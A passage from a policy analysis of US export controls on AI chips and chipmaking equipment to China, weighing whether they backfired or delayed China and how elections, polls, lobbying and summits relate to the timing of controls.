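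The suppliers also stopped selling to some Chinese customers that were not on any list, and found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries over the next three years. The suppliers' revenue and employment fell, but their capital spending did not significantly. The Chinese companies on the lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and foreign suppliers not subject to the controls earned more.

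The study shows that controls move business away from American companies, which is part of what critics mean by a backfire, but not that those companies fell behind technologically. A fall in share prices over a few weeks reflects what investors feared, and for chipmakers the later demand for AI outweighed it many times over. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies that controls should be judged by how American companies stand against their competitors rather than by the revenue they lose. By that measure, the sales that went to other foreign suppliers matter most, since they cost American companies money without denying China much.

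### Controls on chips and controls on equipment

The company studies mostly combine chip controls, which send customers to Huawei, with equipment and memory controls, which limit what Huawei can make.

In 2026 the limits on production matter more than the ban on Nvidia's chips. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so changing the ban would barely affect its sales, while more memory or better chipmaking machines would directly raise its output. That supports the critics of the H200 sales, at least while the shortage lasts.

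Customers still matter to the development of CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. CANN dates from 2018 and is much less mature than CUDA. DeepSeek would have had little reason to help improve CANN if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. The ban on chips may therefore have sped up the development of Huawei's software, even while the controls on memory and equipment held back its hardware.

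Controls on equipment also create customers for Chinese toolmakers, because a Chinese factory that can buy an American machine has little reason to risk an untested Chinese one. This effect should be strongest for simpler machines, which Chinese companies can copy or improve within a few years, and weakest for lithography, where ASML took decades to develop its best machines with suppliers in several countries.

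### The best case that the cutoffs backfired

Before the controls, Beijing had money and a plan, but China's best technology companies bought from foreign suppliers. The controls gave those companies a reason to pay for Chinese factories, memory and software, and to put up with their faults. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern after 2007, particularly among suppliers. The 2024 chip fund suggests that the state responded to the controls too.

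These investments will take years to raise output, so China's weak output in 2026 doesn't refute the claim that the cutoffs sped up its chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that in an optimistic scenario, where Chinese memory production expands rapidly, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. By then China would have suppliers that Washington couldn't cut off, and the US would have lost its leverage. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have kept buying from Nvidia and TSMC, as they did for years after the state told them to become self-sufficient.

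### The best case that they delayed China

Supporters of the controls can accept that they made China more self-sufficient and still argue that they left it weaker. Without them, Huawei could have kept using TSMC, bought memory from South Korea and, years earlier, sold a better chip than the Ascend 950. Chinese AI companies could have bought both those chips and Nvidia's.

A rough calculation suggests how much computing power China has lost. Before the October 2023 rules, China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If it took 20% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, it would receive 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about four times what all Chinese designers will produce. Chinese demand might have grown more slowly than American demand, but even a 10% share would be 2.3 million, twice the domestic output. That is also more than the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies reportedly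 rent abroad and the H200s they bought under licence combined. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

China's progress in 2025 and 2026 also relied on foreign parts that the controls had not yet stopped. Huawei's output rose partly because it used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

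The controls have probably made China more self-sufficient in chips but left it with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Huawei's recent growth would have to continue for years before China's own chip industry made up for the chips Chinese companies have gone without. That may be too late if AI gives a lasting advantage to whoever leads in the late 2020s. The evidence that the controls delay China is strong for the period up to about 2028 but much weaker after that, because nobody knows how well Chinese chip stacking, memory or lithography will work.

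### Findings that would decide between them

Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 will be the most useful test, because the stockpiled memory should be gone by then. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory alone would support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, barely more than Huawei makes in 2026 with foreign help. Much higher output, without large-scale smuggling, would mean the domestic industry had grown faster than supporters of the controls expect. A fall in 2027 would suggest the earlier growth depended on imports.

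Another test of Chinese chips is whether developers can train leading models on them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns, on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If several Chinese developers trained leading models on domestic chips at close to the cost of using Nvidia's, the argument that the controls delay China would be much weaker than if one developer succeeded at great expense.

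Researchers could also repeat the study of the 2007 rule on the 2022 controls, comparing Chinese makers of restricted equipment with those of similar equipment that foreign companies could still sell freely. If the restricted group improved faster in output and productivity, not just in patents, the controls would be the likely cause. If both groups improved at the same rate, the state's earlier plans would be a better explanation.

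The United States would have ended up weaker only if Chinese chips also took customers outside China from American companies. Nvidia has not yet faced much of that competition because Huawei has chosen to keep its chips in China.

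## Voters, lobbies and the election calendar

Ronald Reagan said he was ending the grain embargo to keep a campaign promise. No president has tied a decision on chips to an election so plainly, so evidence that elections influence the chip controls has to come from research on sanctions and tariffs, from polls and lobbying, and from the dates of the decisions.

### How an election could change a chip rule

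The fear of looking weak on China gives a president a reason to tighten controls before an election, but the economic risks are a reason to ease them or delay new ones until after the vote. China usually retaliates against farmers and manufacturers, who live in many more congressional districts than chip designers do. Retaliation can also raise the price of goods such as cars, and sales lost to the controls can lower Nvidia's share price, which affects anyone whose pension is in an index fund.

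Campaign money could push policy toward tighter or looser controls, depending on who gives it. A new majority in Congress can also put pressure on officials, because it takes over the committees and can compel them to testify and hand over documents. Officials who expect that in January have a reason to act in November or December.

Together, these pressures can explain almost any date for a rule change. If BIS tightens a rule in October, an observer can say the president wanted to look tough, and if it waits until late November, that he was afraid of losing farmers' votes.

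### Sanctions as a gesture to voters

Governments keep imposing sanctions although the sanctions often fail. Whang, in *Playing to the Home Crowd?*, suggests that American presidents gain from them at home. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a sanction to a president is

U = P × B − (1 − P) × C + A − K

P is the chance that the target gives way, B the benefit if it does and C the cost if it doesn't. K is the cost of imposing the sanction whatever the outcome, and A is the approval the president gains for acting. Even if the sanction is certain to fail (P = 0), it is worth imposing when A is greater than C + K.

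Whang tested whether sanctions raise presidential approval by comparing 168 American sanctions with 624 months of approval ratings from 1948 to 1999. Approval rose by about 1.2 percentage points in the month after a sanction. In a second model, which allowed for presidents acting on the popularity they expected to gain, the rise was 3.3 points. More serious international crises raised approval by about 4 points. The closeness of an election had no detectable effect on whether presidents imposed sanctions, although unpopular presidents were slightly more likely to do so. The rise in approval is small, and other researchers have looked for it and not found it.

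A chip control resembles the cheap gesture in this model because most voters pay nothing for it. The cost falls on a few companies, which therefore have a strong reason to organise against it. Whang expected members of Congress to be more sensitive to such opposition than presidents, who answer to a broader electorate. The reverse has often been true of chips, with congressional committees voting almost unanimously for tighter controls while presidents have made the exceptions.

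Elections seem to affect sanctions more when a group of voters cares intensely about the target. *Sanctioning the Homeland* studied American sanctions from 1946 to 2005 that were meant to bring about regime change. When a diaspora's share of the electorate in swing states was one percentage point higher, the probability of sanctions on its homeland was 11 points higher. No comparable group of swing-state voters chooses candidates by their position on chip controls. The voters with the most direct stake in the dispute are probably farmers and factory workers, who care about China's response.

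### Tariffs, retaliation and votes

China appears to have understood this in 2018, when it answered Trump's tariffs with tariffs on more than $110 billion of American exports. *Tariffs As Electoral Weapons* (Kim and Margalit, 2021) found that production of the targeted goods was concentrated in Republican counties, particularly those in closely contested congressional districts, and that those areas then turned against Republican candidates. Other governments chose targets in a similar way. *Tariffs and Politics* (Fetzer and Schwarz) cites bourbon from Kentucky, the home state of the Senate's Republican leader, and pork and soybeans from Iowa, the home state of an influential Republican on the agriculture committee.

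Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024), in *Did Trump's trade war impact the 2018 election?*, compared how far each of 3,108 counties depended on industries facing retaliatory tariffs with the change in its Republican vote for the House between 2016 and 2018. They controlled for earlier voting trends and for two other disputes of that year, over health insurance and local taxes. The average county's exposure to foreign retaliation was $194 per worker, half of it from Chinese tariffs on farm goods.

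Republicans lost votes where retaliation was heavier and gained none where American tariffs protected local industries. The losses were largest in counties that Trump had narrowly lost in 2016. Blanchard and colleagues attribute to retaliation about a fifth of the national fall in the Republican vote and ten of the 40 House seats the party lost.

Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, reach a different conclusion about later elections. They compared presidential votes in 2020 and 2024 with those in 2016 across 722 local labour markets. American tariffs had created no detectable jobs in the protected areas by 2023, yet they raised Trump's share of the vote by about 0.81 percentage points on average. Retaliation reduced it by only 0.07 points. Without these effects, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024. He would still have won Pennsylvania, and with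 it the presidency, but by only about 4,000 votes.

The two findings can both be right, since one concerns a midterm election held a few months into the trade war and the other concerns presidential elections held years later. Autor and colleagues also included the 2019 tariffs and used more detailed industry data. When Blanchard and colleagues tried similar changes, their estimate of the harm from retaliation shrank. Subsidies may have mattered too, since farmers received only $5.3 billion of the more than $23 billion before the end of 2018.

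Trump's gains were largest in places that had lost jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues suggest that voters there rewarded him for confronting China, whether or not it helped them financially.

These studies all cover sanctions or tariffs, and none measures how chip controls affect votes. Chip controls could earn politicians some of the same credit for confronting China, but they protect no local factory from imports and attract much less attention than tariffs. The danger from retaliation carries over more directly, because China can respond to chip controls by refusing to buy American soybeans or by withholding the magnets that a car factory in Michigan needs.

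### What Americans say about selling chips to China

When pollsters ask, most Americans favour restrictions, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI policy, surveyed 1,023 likely voters online in June 2026. The institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that 64% wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips when national security requires it, and 25% wanted to maximise exports. The wording favours the first answer, because few people will say they oppose something national security requires.

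In the same poll, the AI Policy Institute described the MATCH Act as making companies in allied nations follow the same rules as American companies "to prevent selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China". 63% supported it, 14% were opposed and 23% were unsure. Support was higher among Republicans (77%) than Democrats (59%). The question didn't mention that allies object or that China might retaliate. For the Chip Security Act, the institute told respondents that exporters would have to "add checks and report signs" of diversion to banned users, again without mentioning any drawbacks.

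American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants the United States to depend less on China, found that 58% of Americans favoured a complete ban on exporting advanced AI chips there, as did majorities in both parties. Younger people were more open to selling weaker chips.

Support was much lower when respondents could decline to take a side. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in April 2025, the month Washington restricted the H20. Asked about "foreign policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI", 40% approved, 17% disapproved and 44% did neither. Some of the people who back a ban in other polls probably have no firm view.

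A poll from May 2026 comes closest to asking about bargaining. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans would prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, and the same share would lower tariffs on China in return for purchases of American farm products. At least four in ten must therefore hold both views. They would bargain over tariffs but deny China the technology, which is roughly the distinction that officials have had trouble maintaining.

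#### The polls about Jensen Huang

A separate group of polls, about the scandal at Nvidia in November 2026, is a poor guide to opinion on chip policy. In YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026), the question was about national security, and only 17% said the affair had not compromised it. Two weeks later YouGov found that 60% disapproved of Trump's part in Huang's reinstatement and 19% approved. Political Wire's *Majority Says Trump Went Too Far On Jensen Huang* (2026) reports a Washington Post-Ipsos poll in which 71% called Trump's intervention inappropriate. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal*, by contrast, describes voters as divided over his role.

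A voter can disapprove of a president lobbying for a chief executive's job and still want Nvidia to sell chips abroad. Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026), released that month, did address policy, and reported that voters wanted to pause Nvidia's sales to China and supported investigations of Nvidia, Huang and Trump. But the question about sales was asked two weeks into a spy scandal, so the answers may reflect anger at Huang as much as views on exports.

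#### How much the issue matters to voters

Few Americans seem likely to base their vote on chip export controls. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) asked registered voters which party would better handle seven top issues. The list included health care, the cost of living and artificial intelligence, but neither China nor chips. On a separate question, 34% approved of Trump's policy towards China and 53% disapproved. That result doesn't show whether those who disapproved found him too soft or too confrontational.

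Evidence from 2025 points towards the second complaint. National Security Action's *American Public Opinion on Trump's Approach to China* (2025) found that 70% of voters worried more about tensions growing into a conflict than about the United States failing to stand up to China. When voters chose their top five foreign policy goals, only 30% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats included stopping China from becoming the dominant world power. Jake Sullivan co-founded the group, which leans Democratic, so it had no obvious interest in finding that voters were relaxed about China's rise.

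Voters see China as a rival. The Reagan Institute's *National Defense Survey* (2025) found that Americans considered it the greatest external threat. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll in which many respondents, particularly Trump's voters, prioritized staying ahead of countries such as China in AI. A candidate can appeal to these concerns by attacking chip sales, even if few voters know which chips are being sold.

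### Lobbying and campaign money

Nvidia has far more at stake in chip exports than any individual voter, but public records reveal little about how much it spends on lobbying over them. Companies report their federal lobbying costs every quarter as a single total with a list of issues, and they don't have to show how much went to each one, such as export controls or taxes. The $1.3 million ZTE spent on lobbying in a couple of months of 2018 is more informative than most such figures because the company then had one overwhelming reason to lobby.

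The reports also miss some of the most useful kinds of influence. Huang's meeting with Trump days before the H20 reversal added almost nothing to reported spending. Trade associations report their own spending, so the cost of a letter that many companies support doesn't appear in any one company's total. In September 2026, industry groups argued that the chip bills would stifle innovation and hand leadership in AI to competitors, according to Roll Call.

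Much of the AI industry's campaign money in the 2026 elections went toward fights over domestic regulation. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, mainly to oppose state AI laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, whose aims include AI safety rules and export controls on AI chips. Neither sum shows how much was spent on chip export policy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

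Nvidia and its allies got their way on the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but not on the chip bills of 2026, so money alone can't explain what Congress did. Lobbying probably works best when few voters are paying attention.

### The dispute during Xi's visit in September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington about six weeks before the midterms. On 23 September the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim used the visit to demand votes on the chip bills. Schumer said Trump "must draw a hard line" and "could take action today". Warren wanted Huang "nowhere near the negotiating table", Roll Call reported.

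The senators could do little more to advance the bills, which Republicans had already agreed to include in the defence bill, and could hardly present them as Democratic ideas. They attacked Trump and Huang instead, which suited a campaign because it combined toughness on China with hostility to a billionaire close to the president.

The White House answered that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Both parties thus competed over who was stricter, as Trump and Biden had on China in 2020. Politicians evidently believed that looking weak on China was dangerous, though there is little polling evidence that chips moved many votes.

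Trump's officials kept bargaining despite the attack. Bessent announced the truce extension on the same day as the news conference, 41 days before an election. If the administration had made its decision mainly out of fear of looking weak, it would have had good reason to avoid announcing the extension so close to the vote.

### Do the dates follow the calendar?

The table lists 13 major tightenings and seven major easings, each dated to the day officials signed, sent, announced or filed it. The last column shows whether the American and Chinese presidents met in person within six weeks before or after that date.

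| Date | Measure | Change | Nearest federal election | Presidents met within six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2018 | Ban on supplying ZTE | Tighter | 205 days before | No |
| 7 June 2018 | Settlement to lift the ZTE ban | Looser | 152 days before | No |
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei added to the Entity List | Tighter | 191 days after | No |
| 29 June 2019 | Trump promises some sales to Huawei | Looser | 235 days after | Yes |
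| 15 May 2020 | First rule on Huawei's foreign-made chips | Tighter | 172 days before | No |
| 17 August 2020 | Second rule on Huawei's foreign-made chips | Tighter | 78 days before | No |
| 18 December 2020 | SMIC added to the Entity List | Tighter | 45 days after | No |
| 7 October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and equipment for all of China | Tighter | 32 days before | Yes |
| 17 October 2023 | New chip limits | Tighter | 343 days after | Yes |
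| 2 December 2024 | Controls on memory and more equipment | Tighter | 27 days after | Yes |
| 15 January 2025 | Foundry rule | Tighter | 71 days after | No |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | 155 days after | No |
| 29 May 2025 | Letters restricting design software | Tighter | 205 days after | No |
| 2 July 2025 | Letters withdrawn | Looser | 239 days after | No |
| 14 July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | Looser | 251 days after | No |
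| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tighter | 328 days after | Yes |
| 30 October 2025 | Agreement to suspend the Affiliates Rule | Looser | 359 days after | Yes |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales | Looser | 330 days before | Yes |
| 23 September 2026 | Truce and suspension extended | Looser | 41 days before | Yes |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote access rule | Tighter | 13 days after | Yes |

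Tightenings don't cluster before elections. Of the 13, two fell in the 90 days before a vote and four in the 90 days after, and chance would put about two in each period. If each date were random and independent, four or more would fall in the 90 days after a vote about once in 16 tries. This suggests that tightenings may cluster after elections, but it is far from proof.

But the dates aren't independent. The Biden administration issued both the December 2024 and January 2025 rules in its last weeks. Counting them as one decision leaves three tightenings out of 12, and chance would produce a result at least that strong about one time in six. The SMIC listing also came from a president who had just lost an election, so three of the four tightenings after a vote came from governments about to leave office. Those governments had a deadline for finishing their work and no further election to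 face. The fourth, the remote access rule, followed a scandal as well as a vote.

The timing of easings has tracked talks with China more closely than American elections. Trump made his promise about Huawei at one summit, and his officials agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule at another. The two easings of July 2025 came within five weeks of the London talks. Only the September 2026 extension fell within 90 days of an election.

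But tightenings also occurred near summits. Five of the 13 tightenings and four of the seven easings came within six weeks of a meeting between the presidents, although only a little over a fifth of the time since 2018 was that close to one. Four of the five tightenings came before the presidents met, while all four easings came during or after a meeting or visit. That fits bargaining in Trump's case, since an easing can be part of a summit's outcome. Biden also tightened controls shortly before meeting Xi in 2022 and 2023, but is not known to have offered to relax them when they met.

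The influence of summits on the timing of export controls is also hard to separate from that of elections. Six of the nine meetings between the American and Chinese presidents since 2018 took place between late October and early December, when many international summits are held and when, every second year, Americans vote. A rule issued in October 2022, for example, came shortly before both a midterm election and a meeting of the two presidents.

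Twenty decisions by two presidents are too few to separate these influences. Another analyst might leave out the design software letters or add smaller Entity List decisions, and changing two or three cases would alter the pattern. A better test would use the dates on which officials began drafting each rule, including any rules they shelved for fear of retaliation, but governments rarely publish those dates.
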